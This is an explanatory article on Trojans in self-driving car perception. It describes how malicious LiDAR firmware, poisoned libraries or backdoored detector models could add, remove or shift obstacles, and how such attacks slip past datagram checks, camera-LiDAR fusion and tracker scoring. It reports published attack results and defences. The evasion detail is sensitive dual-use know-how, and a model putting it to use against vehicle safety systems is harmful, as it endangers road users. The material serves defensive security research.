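# Hardware and Software Trojans in Self-Driving Car Perception

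## How a self-driving car perceives, and what a Trojan is

A self-driving car measures its surroundings many times a second and plans its path from those measurements. Perception is the part of the system that turns camera images, laser ranges and radar echoes into a list of nearby objects, each with a position, a size and a speed. A Trojan is a hidden malicious change to hardware, a program or a trained model. It stays inactive until some condition triggers it, so a car that carries one can pass its tests and drive normally. Once active, a Trojan in the perception system could remove a real obstacle from the list or add one that does not exist.

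Many of these cars combine cameras with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Baidu's Apollo driving software and Waymo's vehicles both use this combination. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies attacks on a single sensor in systems that combine the two.

### From laser echo to brakes

Suppose a car is stopped in the lane 40 metres ahead. The LiDAR fires a pulse of infrared light, some of the light bounces off the car's rear, and a photodetector times the echo. The 80-metre round trip takes about 267 nanoseconds, and half that time multiplied by the speed of light gives the range. Part of a pulse can hit the edge of the car while the rest continues to a wall behind it, so sensors commonly register the two strongest echoes, which *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2026) calls dual-return processing. Processors inside the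 sensor then filter the echoes and send the results to the car's main computer in datagrams, which are packets with a fixed format.

The format leaves little room for surprises. A datagram from the LiDAR manufacturer Ouster contains a header, one or more columns of measurements and a footer, and each column has one block of data per laser channel; Ouster's *Lidar Data* gives between 32 and 256 channels, depending on the sensor. The Velodyne HDL-32E, a common research sensor, needs about 175 datagrams to cover one full sweep. Each block carries a range $r$. The direction of the beam comes from the position of the column in the sweep and from a table of fixed beam angles, as Ouster's *Sensor Data* explains. Leaving aside a small correction for where in the housing the beam starts, a range $r$ at azimuth $\theta$ and elevation $\phi$ becomes a point in space by

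$$x = r\cos\phi\cos\theta,\qquad y = r\cos\phi\sin\theta,\qquad z = r\sin\phi .$$

All the points from one sweep make up the point cloud. A program that altered $r$ alone could move a point only along its beam, toward the sensor or away from it.

An object detector, usually a neural network, takes the point cloud and returns three-dimensional boxes, each with a confidence score. For the stationary car, it should return one box about 40 metres away. A second detector takes the camera image and returns flat boxes with labels such as "car" or "pedestrian". A flat box shows an object's direction much better than its distance, because a small car nearby and a large one farther away can fill the same patch of the image. The object could be at any depth within the wedge of space behind the box, which is called a frustum.

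Detections flicker from frame to frame, so a tracker strings them together into tracks, one running estimate per object. A common design is the Kalman filter, which predicts where each object should be next and corrects the prediction with the new detection. The version in Hallyburton and colleagues' study holds ten numbers for each object: three for position, three for velocity and four for the box. The tracker also has to decide whether an object is there at all. For this it keeps a score, the logarithm of the odds that the track is real:

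$$L_k = L_{k-1} + \Delta L_k, \qquad \Delta L_k = \log(1-P_D)\ \text{when no detection matches.}$$

Here $P_D$ is the probability that the detector finds an object that is present. If $P_D$ is 0.9, each frame without a match lowers the score by about 2.3, while a detection close to the predicted position raises it. Only tracks that score above a threshold go on to the rest of the system. The tracker therefore tends to drop a phantom that appears in only one frame, so an attacker who wants the car to react has to keep the phantom moving plausibly over several frames.

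The software uses the confirmed tracks to predict where each object will go, then plans a path and sends steering and braking commands to the car's control units. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies of attacks on perception, that every stage relies on the output of the stage before it. An error in an early stage can therefore affect all the later ones. When Hallyburton and colleagues altered only the LiDAR data in simulation, Apollo braked hard in an empty lane for an obstacle that did not exist.

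### Where camera and LiDAR meet

Sensor fusion combines data from the two sensors into one estimate of the scene. Some systems merge the raw data before any detector runs, which requires precise calibration and a lot of computing power. Hallyburton and colleagues focus on designs that merge later, and the stage at which merging happens matters a great deal for their purposes.

In fusion at the detection stage, each sensor has its own detector, but the two share a tracker. The software projects the LiDAR's 3D box into the camera image and checks how much it overlaps a camera box. If the overlap is large enough, the software treats the two as one object and takes the distance from the LiDAR. Suppose a Trojan shifts the stationary car's points from 40 metres to 15 without changing their direction. The projected box still falls on the right part of the image, so the two detections match and the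 software accepts the wrong distance.

Track-to-track fusion gives each sensor its own tracker and compares the resulting tracks. The camera side must then estimate distance from a single image, which geometry alone cannot determine, and the networks that attempt it rely on context in the picture. Still, a rough camera track at about 40 metres clearly conflicts with a LiDAR track at 15 metres, and the software can act on that conflict, although it cannot easily work out which sensor is wrong. The design that Hallyburton and colleagues tested treats an object tracked by only one sensor as fake and drops it, which protects the car against phantom objects but risks discarding real ones. It also missed somewhat more objects than the other designs when not under attack.

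### Trigger, payload and place of insertion

Every Trojan has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the action it then takes. The US standards agency NIST (2025) adds that the trigger must be rare in normal operation. A Trojan that activated every week would degrade the system's ordinary performance, and someone would investigate. A Trojan's location determines who could have inserted it and what kind of inspection might find it.

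A hardware Trojan is extra or altered circuitry in a chip. *TrojanLoC* (2025) lists the points at which it can enter, from the written specification through the logic design to manufacturing. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) distinguishes Trojans triggered when several internal signals coincide from those triggered by a sequence of events, often using a counter. Both kinds are hard to find by testing because their triggers are rare. If the trigger is one particular value of a 32-bit number, a random test input hits it about once in 4.3 billion tries. Payloads can leak data, override a control signal, shut a function down or slightly degrade it, according to *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025). In a self-driving car, for example, a Trojan in a LiDAR's processing chip could count the chip's operating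 cycles and, after a very long count, blank every distance reading straight ahead.

Sensor firmware is the program that runs inside the sensor. In an experiment, Hallyburton and Pajic put dormant code into a LiDAR's firmware and activated it from outside with a modulated light signal. The code could then insert points for a nonexistent person or delete the points of a real obstacle. They chose light after considering other triggers. With a timer, the attacker cannot control what surrounds the car when the code activates, and the timer may go off during testing before the sensor ships. Code that waits for a certain scene has to interpret the scene, which uses up the sensor's limited computing resources and makes the code easier to notice. A network message requires access to the network.

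Ordinary software on the main computer offers more room to hide a Trojan. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes Trojans hidden in the library files and functions that neural networks depend on, such as those of TensorFlow and PyTorch. A library with such a Trojan might resize camera images correctly until a certain date, then start blurring the middle of each image, where the road ahead appears.

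A trained model can carry a Trojan without any malicious code, because the harmful behaviour lies in the model's learned parameters. Researchers usually call this a backdoor. An attacker can change the parameters directly, or can alter some of the training examples (the share altered is the poisoning rate) so that the model learns to connect a pattern with a chosen mistake. For example, a detector might find pedestrians reliably except when one wears a jacket with a particular print. Jin and colleagues stress that such a model performs normally on clean inputs, so an accuracy test without the pattern won't reveal the backdoor. Terms vary, and NIST also allows "trojan" to mean the backdoor pattern itself, which other sources call only the trigger.

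Where a Trojan is inserted also limits the damage it can do. A Trojan in the LiDAR corrupts the data before any model receives them, so it works with whichever detector the carmaker has installed. A backdoor in a model stops working if the carmaker replaces that model with a clean one, but it reaches every car that runs the backdoored version.

### Spoofing and adversarial examples

Spoofing is one of two better-known attacks that produce similar results without any hidden change. The attacker deceives an intact sensor from outside, for instance by firing laser pulses at a LiDAR so that it registers false echoes. Hallyburton and Pajic explain that this is demanding against a moving car, because the attacker must aim precisely, match the timing of the scan and keep going for as long as the effect should last. Their own attack also involves pointing light at a LiDAR, but the light carries only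 a short key. Code already inside the sensor creates the false points and continues without further help from the attacker.

An adversarial example is an input crafted to fool an unaltered model. The attacker searches for small changes to an image, or a shape for a roadside object, that exploit weaknesses left by ordinary training. An adversarial sticker and a backdoor trigger on a stop sign might look alike to a passer-by, but the sticker has to suit the model's existing weaknesses. A backdoor attacker can choose almost any pattern as the trigger, because the tampered training makes the model respond to it. A clean copy of the same model would not be especially likely to react to that pattern.

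Spoofing and Trojans also differ in the effort they require. An attacker has to repeat spoofing for each car and each occasion, but a Trojan has to be inserted successfully only once, perhaps at a supplier, to reach every unit with the same chip, firmware or model. Hallyburton and Pajic base much of their case for concern on this difference. Their argument leaves open how hard that one insertion is, and a defender could fairly reply that spoofing equipment is easier to get than a place in a sensor maker's development team.

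### What the attacker knows

Studies also make different assumptions about what the attacker knows, and a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing them. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its structure and training data. NIST concedes that this is a very strong assumption but defends it as a way to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between, for example by knowing a network's structure but not its parameters.

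Hallyburton and colleagues consider a more limited, partial-information attacker, who has access to only one sensor's data. If the sensor is a LiDAR, this attacker can read and change its datagrams and knows its datasheet specifications, such as resolution and field of view. The attacker does not initially know the sensor's height above the road or whether the car has other sensors. The attacker also has no access to the detector, tracker or planner, and so cannot test whether a change works. Some earlier black-box work assumed a better-informed attacker, with an accurate picture of the scene beforehand.

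This attacker has less knowledge but is not the weakest overall, because they can rewrite a LiDAR's output from within, which a roadside spoofer cannot do. The study assumes the attacker already has this access. A backdoor attacker can also have access without full knowledge of the system. Someone who slips altered pictures into a training set may never learn what network the carmaker trains on them.

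### The common measures

In a single frame, a false detection is a box where no object exists, and a missed detection is a real object without a box. A false track is a track of a nonexistent object, and a missed track is a real object without a track. Tracks matter more for safety because the planner uses them. Since perception makes mistakes even without an attack, Hallyburton and colleagues run each recorded scene with and without the attack and report the difference per frame. An increase of 0.5 false tracks means one additional false track for every two frames, on average.

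Attack success rate is the share of triggered cases in which the attacker's intended error occurs. What it measures depends on that error. For a backdoored classifier, it may be the share of marked images that receive the attacker's label. Hallyburton and colleagues measure the share of driving scenes in which the attack increases the number of unsafe frames, so their rates are not comparable with a classifier's.

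Calling a frame unsafe requires a rule, and the usual choice is responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS, from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. On a single lane, RSS asks for a gap large enough that the rear car avoids a collision even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. With $v_r$ and $v_f$ for the speeds of the rear and front cars, the minimum gap is

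$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}.$$

The rear car may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{acc}}$ during its response time $\rho$, and then brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$. The front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. If the gap is smaller than the safe distance, the situation is dangerous, and the rear car must brake once its response time has passed. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) notes that with several lanes, a situation is dangerous only if the sideways gap is also too small.

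Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors think regulators should set the parameter values. For example, with a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s² and minimum braking of 4 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s needs a gap of 29 metres to a stationary car, so one 40 metres ahead is no danger. If a Trojan moves the stationary car's points to 15 metres, the rule labels the scene dangerous and the moving car brakes unnecessarily. At 20 m/s the required gap is 81.5 metres, so the stationary car 40 metres ahead is dangerous, but if the Trojan deletes it, the rule has no gap to check and raises no alarm.

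RSS cannot catch this by itself. Its inventors assume that hardware and software work without error, and *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the equations need correct measurements. To judge an attack, a researcher has to compare the scene the car perceives with the actual scene. On recorded drives, Hallyburton and colleagues checked only for safe scenes that the car took to be unsafe. Deleting an obstacle produces the opposite error, an unsafe scene that the car takes to be safe, so their safety scores make object removal look almost harmless. They say that this kind of error needs testing in a simulator.

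Researchers who plant a Trojan show what it could do, but not that anyone else has planted one. Hallyburton and Pajic developed their LiDAR malware in a closed test environment with technical support from the vendor, and they say they did not exploit a weakness in its production supply chain. Inspections and incident records would be needed to determine whether Trojans have reached cars on the road.

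## What theory says about one compromised sensor

A Trojan in a LiDAR corrupts one of several data streams reaching the car's main computer. To cause a dangerous error, the attacker has to get false distances past both the checks on that stream and the comparison with the cameras. Geometry and probability show a good deal about how far this is possible, even without an experiment.

### What the attacker can work out

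The partial-information attacker of Hallyburton and colleagues starts with little more than the sensor's datasheet and the layout of its datagrams, and assumes that the LiDAR sits level on the car. Code inside the sensor can read and change the timestamp on each datagram.

The attacker can also work out the scanning rate from successive timestamps in the data stream, and the sensor's height from the lowest beams, which mostly hit the road. If a beam points at an angle $\phi$ below the horizontal and returns a range $\rho$, the height is $h = \rho\sin\phi$. For example, a beam 10 degrees below the horizontal with a range of 10 metres puts the sensor about 1.7 metres above the road. The attacker needs this height to place a false car at road level.

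Finding real vehicles takes more work. Hallyburton and colleagues give their attacker a small neural network that detects objects in the point cloud, and a tracker that waits until a promising target has persisted for several frames. The network makes many mistakes, but the attacker needs only one good target and can wait for it. They also list object positions among the things the attacker lacks, which appears inconsistent with having a detector, but they seem to mean that the attacker has to estimate the positions rather than being given them. They concede that a sensor's processor may be too weak to run a neural network, and suggest compressing the network or working from a simpler top-down view.

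Some attacks, such as reverse replay, require no knowledge of the scene. The malicious code stores recent sweeps and resends them in reverse order with current timestamps, so a car that was pulling away appears to approach. On a fairly straight road, the car's path covers much the same part of the camera image in either direction, so the replayed car often overlaps a genuine bounding box from the camera.

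The attacker cannot access the rest of the car and so gets only indirect feedback from the sensor's range readings, which differ depending on whether the car brakes hard or keeps going.

### Four checks on the data stream

The rigid format of the datagrams gives the receiving software something to check. Hallyburton and colleagues define four tests, and the data must pass all of them:

- The number of points in a sweep must not exceed a maximum. A LiDAR that reports one return per beam direction cannot produce more points than it has directions, and one that reports two returns cannot produce more than twice that number.
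- The number of points must not fall below a minimum. Some pulses never come back, such as those that go into open sky, but most do.
- The datagrams must arrive on time. If $y$ is the difference between the expected and the measured interval, and $\sigma$ is its usual spread, then $(y/\sigma)^2$ must stay below a threshold $\gamma$.
- When the sensor reports two returns per beam, the second range must be larger than the first.

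A usable threshold for the timing test has to be much looser than $\gamma = 3.84$. At that value, ordinary Gaussian noise would make 5% of datagrams fail, or about nine of the 175 in each sweep of the Velodyne sensor.

A changed distance can pass all four tests. Suppose a car is 30 metres ahead and a Trojan overwrites the measured ranges to it with 15 metres. Each beam still returns one point, so the count stays the same, and the datagrams leave on schedule. If the sensor reports two returns per beam, the Trojan also has to keep the second range larger than the first, which takes one comparison.

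Erasing a car's points lowers the total count only slightly. Seen from behind at 15 metres, a car 1.8 metres wide covers just under 7 degrees of a 360-degree sweep, so erasing it removes less than 2% of the points. A minimum count high enough to detect that loss would also raise an alarm whenever the self-driving car left a built-up street for open country. The attacker can avoid even this small drop by replacing the hidden car's ranges with estimates of the background behind it.

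The tests do stop cruder changes. An attacker who adds or drops many datagrams disrupts the timing, and the fixed geometry of the beams prevents large changes of direction. Signing or encrypting the datagrams adds little protection, because the Trojan can alter the ranges beforehand.

A stricter receiver could check whether the scene is physically plausible. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, describe CARLO, a spoofing defence that looks for laser points that seem to have passed through a detected object. A solid car would have blocked those beams. But when code inside the sensor changes a beam's only range reading from 30 metres to 15, no point remains at 30. If the code alters every beam that would have hit the false car, it leaves the same gap in the points behind the car as a real one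 would.

Hallyburton and Pajic add that such malware generates the returns itself, so the attacker can also match their density and reflectance to the scene. They did not test anomaly detectors against their attack but recommend doing so.

### The right direction at the wrong distance

A camera can independently check a compromised lidar, but its two-dimensional bounding boxes don't give an object's distance. A car 1.8 metres wide at 30 metres fills about 3.4 degrees of the camera's view, and so does an object 0.9 metres wide at 15 metres, because both have a width-to-distance ratio of 0.06. The frustum attack of 2021 exploits this ambiguity by placing false lidar points in the frustum, the region of space that projects onto a real car's camera box. Points anywhere in that region agree with the box, so the attacker needs to know only roughly where the car is.

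However, halving every range in the frustum would not produce a convincing car. The result would be half as wide and half as tall, and it would not touch the road. If the LiDAR is 1.8 metres above the road, a beam that reaches the bottom of the tyres at 30 metres has dropped only 0.9 metres at 15 metres, so the shrunken car would float 0.9 metres above the road. A detector trained on real cars might well fail to detect it.

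The attacker therefore has good reason to insert a full-size car standing on the road at 15 metres, but this car no longer fits the camera's box. Its projection into the image is about twice as wide and twice as high as the box around the real car. Fusion software commonly measures the fit by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. At best the camera's box lies entirely inside the larger one, and then

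$$\text{IoU} = \left(\frac{d_{\text{false}}}{d_{\text{true}}}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{15}{30}\right)^2 = 0.25 .$$

Perspective usually reduces the IoU a little, because the nearer car also appears lower in the image. For a camera 1.65 metres above the road and a car 1.5 metres tall, the IoU is about 0.22.

The software determines whether an overlap of 0.22 counts as a match. *EagerMOT* (Kim, Ošep and Leal-Taixé, 2021) describes the tracker that Hallyburton and colleagues used for fusion at the detection stage. For KITTI, a standard collection of recorded drives, the tracker accepts any overlap above 0.01. For nuScenes, another such collection, it requires 0.3 for every type of object except trailers. The false car at 15 metres would therefore match only under the KITTI setting. By the formula above, an attacker could make a car at 30 metres appear as close as 3 metres with a threshold of 0.01,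 but no closer than 16.4 metres with a threshold of 0.3. Kim and colleagues designed the tracker for accuracy and do not discuss attackers. A stricter threshold can also reject correct matches, because boxes from uncompromised sensors can overlap poorly when something hides part of an object.

A successful match also harms the real car's track. EagerMOT pairs each camera box with at most one LiDAR box, so the false car takes the camera box that belongs to the real one. The real car's track then gets no update from either sensor, and with the KITTI settings the tracker discards it after three frames. Hallyburton and colleagues (2021) call the combined effect a translation because the car appears to have moved.

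### How a false object gets confirmed

An attacker may also want an obstacle on an empty road, where no camera box exists to match. In trackers that keep a running score for each track, the outcome then depends on how much the score falls when one sensor finds nothing. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that the track belongs to a real object, $H_0$ the hypothesis that it is a false alarm, and $D$ the data so far. The score is

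$$L = \log\frac{P(D\mid H_1)\,P_0(H_1)}{P(D\mid H_0)\,P_0(H_0)},$$

where $P_0$ is the probability before any data arrive. The probability that the object is real is then $e^L/(1+e^L)$, so a score of 0 means even odds and a score of 5 means 99.3%.

The ratio is a product with one factor per frame, as in *BASE* (2023), a paper on tracking many objects at once, so its logarithm is a running sum. This is where the penalty for a miss, $\log(1-P_D)$, comes from. A detector misses a real object with probability $1-P_D$, whereas it almost certainly finds nothing where nothing exists, so a miss multiplies the odds by about $1-P_D$. When a detection $Z$ does arrive, the tracker compares how likely a real object was to produce it with the usual density of false alarms, $\lambda_{FA}$. *Framework for Network-Constrained Tracking of Cyclists and Pedestrians* (2022) gives the resulting change in the score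 as

$$\Delta L = \log\frac{P_D\,p(Z)}{\lambda_{FA}},$$

where $p(Z)$ is higher the closer the detection falls to the predicted position.

In this illustrative example, a Trojan makes the LiDAR report a car that does not exist. Each false detection raises the score by 3.0, which means that a real object would be about 20 times as likely as random clutter to produce such a detection. The camera finds nothing, and at a detection probability of 0.9, each miss lowers the score by 2.3. The score therefore rises by 0.7 per frame. If it starts at 0, it passes a threshold of 5 in the eighth frame, which takes less than a second at ten frames per second.

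By then the camera has missed the car eight times in a row. If misses are independent, the chance of missing a real car in plain view that many times is one in 100 million. The tracker confirms the car anyway, because eight well-placed LiDAR detections would be even less likely to come from random clutter. An attacker's false detections aren't random, but the score has no term for the possibility of an attack.

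Hallyburton and colleagues point out that the false object succeeds whenever the gain from one sensor exceeds the penalty from the other. Smooth motion helps the attacker. Measurement noise scatters a real car's detections around the predicted position, which lowers its score by an average of 1.5 points per frame in three dimensions if the errors are Gaussian. A false car that lands exactly where the tracker predicts would lose no points, although in practice the detector adds some noise.

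A designer could raise the penalty for each camera miss by increasing the tracker's assumed camera detection rate. At 95%, the penalty is 3.0, which cancels the LiDAR's gain in this example, and at 99% it is 4.6. But then the tracker would also drop a real car that the camera misses because of glare, even while the LiDAR detects it perfectly.

EagerMOT avoids the problem by keeping no such score and confirming a track only if the camera has updated it in the last few frames. A false car on an empty stretch of road would stay unconfirmed. But because the overlap threshold is only 0.01, a false car could be confirmed if it barely overlaps another vehicle's camera box.

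### A separate score for each sensor

The total score doesn't show that all the support comes from one sensor, so Hallyburton and colleagues' data-asymmetry monitor also keeps a score for each sensor. A track must pass the usual threshold, and the difference between the two sensors' scores must stay within a limit.

In the example, the LiDAR's score rises by 3.0 per frame while the camera's falls by 2.3. When the total reaches the threshold in the eighth frame, the LiDAR's score is 24 and the camera's is −18.4, a difference of 42.4. Any limit below that difference would mark the track as invalid, and a limit of 20 would do so in the fourth frame.

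The limit needs careful tuning because the scores accumulate. Suppose a real car gains 3.0 per frame from the LiDAR and 2.0 from the camera. The gap between the scores grows by 1.0 per frame, and after 20 frames the monitor would reject a car that both sensors detected in every frame. A working version would have to balance the gains or cap the scores. Designers also have to allow for areas the cameras do not cover. A LiDAR track behind the self-driving car may lack camera support only because no camera points that way.

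The monitor checks whether both sensors support a track, but not whether they agree on the distance. If the attacker moves a real car's points along the frustum and the camera's box still matches, both scores rise and the difference stays small. A reverse replay can pass for the same reason when the replayed car overlaps a genuine camera box.

### Comparing distances

To detect a false distance, the software needs a second estimate. Track-to-track fusion gets one from the camera images, then pairs camera tracks with LiDAR tracks by position and merges each pair.

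The defence depends on how accurately the camera estimates distance. Suppose the camera's estimate for the car at 30 metres has a standard error of 3 metres, an assumed figure because Hallyburton and colleagues do not report one. A LiDAR track at 15 metres is then five standard errors away, so the software will not pair the two tracks, and the frustum attack fails to produce a confirmed false car. With a standard error of 6 metres, the difference is only 2.5 standard errors. Random error alone would produce a larger difference about once in 80 comparisons, so a system that rejected every such pair would often reject real cars.

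Even with the better camera, a Trojan could change the car's reported distance from 30 metres to 21 without breaking the match, if the software pairs tracks that are up to three standard errors apart. The earlier safety example required a gap of 29 metres at 10 m/s, so this smaller shift would still make a safe scene look dangerous. The merged track would also tend to follow the false distance, because merging gives more weight to more precise estimates and LiDAR distances are normally much more precise than the camera's. However, the partial-information attacker knows neither the camera's accuracy nor the pairing limit, and would have to guess how large a shift would preserve the match.

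A shift too large for the software to pair the two tracks also does damage, because the design then loses the real car. Suppose the LiDAR track is at 15 metres and the camera track is at 30. Unpaired, each track has only one sensor behind it, so the design drops both the false car at 15 metres and the real car at 30.

Hallyburton and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their defences can tell whether an attacker has added a fake object to one sensor's data or removed a real one. Either attack makes the sensors disagree, and both defences assume that the object is fake. They suggest that future versions could look for inconsistencies in the data around the object. They also note that an attacker who made the sensors disagree about every object at once would be easy to notice.

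### Why two sensors are not enough

A better algorithm could not fully solve this problem, because two sensors do not provide enough information. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved a general limit for systems of the form

$$x^{(t+1)} = A x^{(t)}, \qquad y^{(t)} = C x^{(t)} + e^{(t)} .$$

Here $x$ is the true state, such as the distance and relative speed of the car ahead. The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes, and $C$ describes what each of the $p$ sensors should measure. The vector $e$ contains the errors the attacker adds. The attacker controls at most $q$ sensors, always the same ones, and can add any values to their readings. The receiver has to recover the true state from the readings $y$ without information about which sensors are compromised.

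Fawzi and colleagues show that this is possible only if any difference between two states would affect the readings of more than $2q$ sensors. There are $p$ sensors, so $q$ must be less than $p/2$. Two sensors therefore cannot tolerate any compromised sensors, three can tolerate at most one, and five can tolerate at most two. Almost all systems of this form reach this limit.

The proof constructs two explanations for the same data. Suppose the LiDAR puts a car at 15 metres and the camera puts it at 30. The car may be at 15 metres and the camera data false, or it may be at 30 metres and the LiDAR data false. Each explanation requires exactly one compromised sensor and produces the same readings. Whichever one the software picks, it would be wrong in the other case. More readings do not help if the false data continue to describe a car that moves according to the model.

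The same condition explains the frustum problem. When the camera supplies only flat boxes, the LiDAR is in effect the only distance sensor, so the software has no second distance to compare with the LiDAR's. With a distance estimate from the camera, the software could detect a disagreement but not determine which sensor is wrong. If a radar also measured the distance and agreed with the camera, the software could reject the LiDAR's value.

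Real roads do not exactly meet the theorem's assumptions of linear, known motion and noise-free sensors. Drivers brake unexpectedly, and distance estimates from uncompromised sensors can differ by metres, so small false shifts can go unnoticed among ordinary errors.

The theorem places no limits on the true state, but a tracker usually has some history, which helps the defender. If both sensors put a car at 30 metres a tenth of a second ago, it can't be at 15 metres now, so the software can identify the sensor whose reading jumped as the faulty one. This works only against sudden changes. A false car that comes closer over several seconds looks much like a real one that is braking, and the older the last reliable reading is, the fewer positions it rules out.

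The count also assumes that a Trojan in one sensor doesn't imply a Trojan in the others. Three LiDARs from the same production run could all carry the same malicious firmware, so a single insertion would give the attacker control of all three. A different kind of sensor from a different supplier would help more than another identical LiDAR.

Another way to break the tie is to use evidence from outside the measurements, which Hallyburton and Pajic call an independent trust anchor. In attestation, for example, a sensor sends a cryptographic report of the code it is running, and another device checks the report. If the LiDAR failed that check, that would be a reason to trust the camera instead.

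Without such evidence, a car with one camera and one LiDAR needs a fixed policy for disagreements. If it brakes for every object that either sensor detects, one compromised sensor can stop it by reporting a phantom object. If it brakes only for objects that both detect, the same sensor can hide a real obstacle. Always using the LiDAR's distance is sensible when both sensors work properly, but it lets a LiDAR Trojan cause either error. The car could slow down whenever the sensors disagree, which would make collisions less severe. However, detectors regularly disagree without any attack, so the car would often slow down unnecessarily.

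## Tests on recorded drives and in simulation

Researchers test attacks on a single sensor mainly in two ways. They change one sensor's data in a recorded drive and run perception software on the result, or they change the sensor data that driving software receives as it controls a simulated car. A recording contains real traffic and sensor noise, but the car in it can't brake or swerve in response to the attack. A simulated car can, but its surroundings are much simpler than a real street.

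### The frustum attack on fusion systems

Some of the early evidence comes from research on spoofing. In their 2021 study of the frustum attack, Hallyburton and colleagues assumed that a spoofer outside the car could add up to 200 false points to each LiDAR sweep, as earlier laboratory experiments had done. The perception software receives the same false points whether a laser or a Trojan produced them, so the results also matter for compromised sensors.

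The first, naive attack placed points in the pattern of a partly hidden car without accounting for the camera image. It generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion systems tested. The fourth, EPNet, did worse, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. These first results suggested that adding a camera was a good defence.

Hallyburton and colleagues tested the frustum attack on the KITTI validation recordings. For each car that a detector had found, they placed between 2 and 200 points in the car's frustum, at distances from 10 metres in front of the car to 30 metres behind it. They repeated this for seven detectors, three of which used only LiDAR, and simulated more than 75 million attacks in all. The attack could produce a false object in the frustum of nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres away. At 35 metres, it could also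 hide about half of the real cars from every detector except EPNet.

In these figures, a car counted as attackable if any one of the many combinations of point count and distance worked. An attacker who cannot see the detector's output cannot tell which combination will work, so the average attack would succeed less often than these figures suggest. But other results suggest that the attacker would not need to be very precise. The smallest number of points that worked was below 20 on average for nearly all the detectors, and randomly scattered points did about as well as points in the outline of a car. In one example, 20 random points placed 7 metres behind a car drew the detector away from the 238 genuine points on the car.

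Existing defences against spoofing did little to stop the attacks. CARLO, which checks for beams that seem to pass through a solid object, missed between 92% and 100% of them, depending on the detector. ShadowCatcher, which checks whether the empty region behind an object looks like a real shadow, stopped more. With the fusion systems, it still missed 58% to 91% of attacks and wrongly rejected 64% to 97% of genuine objects. Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt both defences because no source code was available, and their version of ShadowCatcher performed worse than originally reported. They attributed this partly to the original tests, which had used the true positions of objects instead of a detector's estimates.

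A false detection must also survive tracking, and the evidence that it can is weaker. Hallyburton and colleagues present two scenes they selected. At an intersection, they injected false points ten times over two seconds, and the tracker accepted eight of the resulting detections. It then predicted a collision in just over a second. On a highway, five injections in one second made a car that was keeping pace appear to pull away, which could make adaptive cruise control speed up.

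They also tried the attack on Apollo, but could not change sensor data while their simulator was running, so they recorded a simulated drive, added the false points, ran Apollo on the altered recording and replayed Apollo's commands in the simulator. The car made an emergency stop in its lane. Once the car braked, the recording no longer matched what its sensors would have detected, so the test could show only the start of the reaction.

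### Five attacks from inside the LiDAR

In *What Would Trojans Do?*, Hallyburton and colleagues moved the attacker into the sensor. The new attacker does not have to aim a laser and can overwrite genuine ranges as well as add false ones. They designed eight attacks and tested five:

- **False object.** The malicious code changes ranges so that a car appears 15 metres ahead. It keeps the car there for 2.5 seconds while the tracker builds a track, then moves it to within 1 metre over the next 4.5 seconds.
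- **Forward replay.** The code stores sweeps and later resends them in their original order.
- **Reverse replay.** The code resends the stored sweeps backwards.
- **Object removal.** The code finds a real object and replaces its ranges with estimates of the background.
- **Frustum translation.** The code removes a real object and inserts a false one in the same direction at another distance.

The false car moves smoothly, without a sudden jump that would cause the tracker to reject it. The car's acceleration grows steadily from zero, so after half of the 4.5 seconds it has moved less than 2 metres. By the end it is closing at about 9 metres per second.

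Object removal and frustum translation depend on the attacker's object detector, which had a true positive rate of 57%. After tracking and scoring the candidates, however, the code chose real objects as its targets about 95% of the time.

Hallyburton and colleagues ran the attacks against four designs. The first used only LiDAR. The second, called plain fusion here, used the EagerMOT tracker to match LiDAR boxes with 2D camera boxes. The third added the data-asymmetry monitor to plain fusion, and the fourth used track-to-track fusion. All four had the same LiDAR detector, PointPillars, so an attack had the same effect on LiDAR detections in each, and any difference in the outcome came from the later stages.

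The recordings consisted of 36 KITTI scenes of 150 frames each and 135 nuScenes scenes of 40 frames each, or 5,400 frames from each collection. A scene counted as unsafe if the attack made at least one additional frame unsafe under the RSS rule.

### Scenes that the attacks made look dangerous

The table gives the share of scenes that each attack made unsafe by this measure, with KITTI before the slash and nuScenes after it.

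| Attack | LiDAR only | Plain fusion | Fusion with monitor | Track-to-track fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.56 / 0.36 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Forward replay | 0.33 / 0.31 | 0.44 / 0.31 | 0.28 / 0.17 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Reverse replay | 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.44 / 0.23 | 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.02 |
| Object removal | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.03 |
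| Frustum translation | 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.35 / 0.41 | 0.00 / 0.01 |

Against LiDAR alone, the false-object attack succeeded almost every time. With plain camera-LiDAR fusion, it succeeded in about half of the KITTI scenes and a third of the nuScenes scenes. Fusion hardly helped against frustum translation, in which the false car lines up with a real one in the camera image. On KITTI, fusion did worse than LiDAR alone against both replay attacks.

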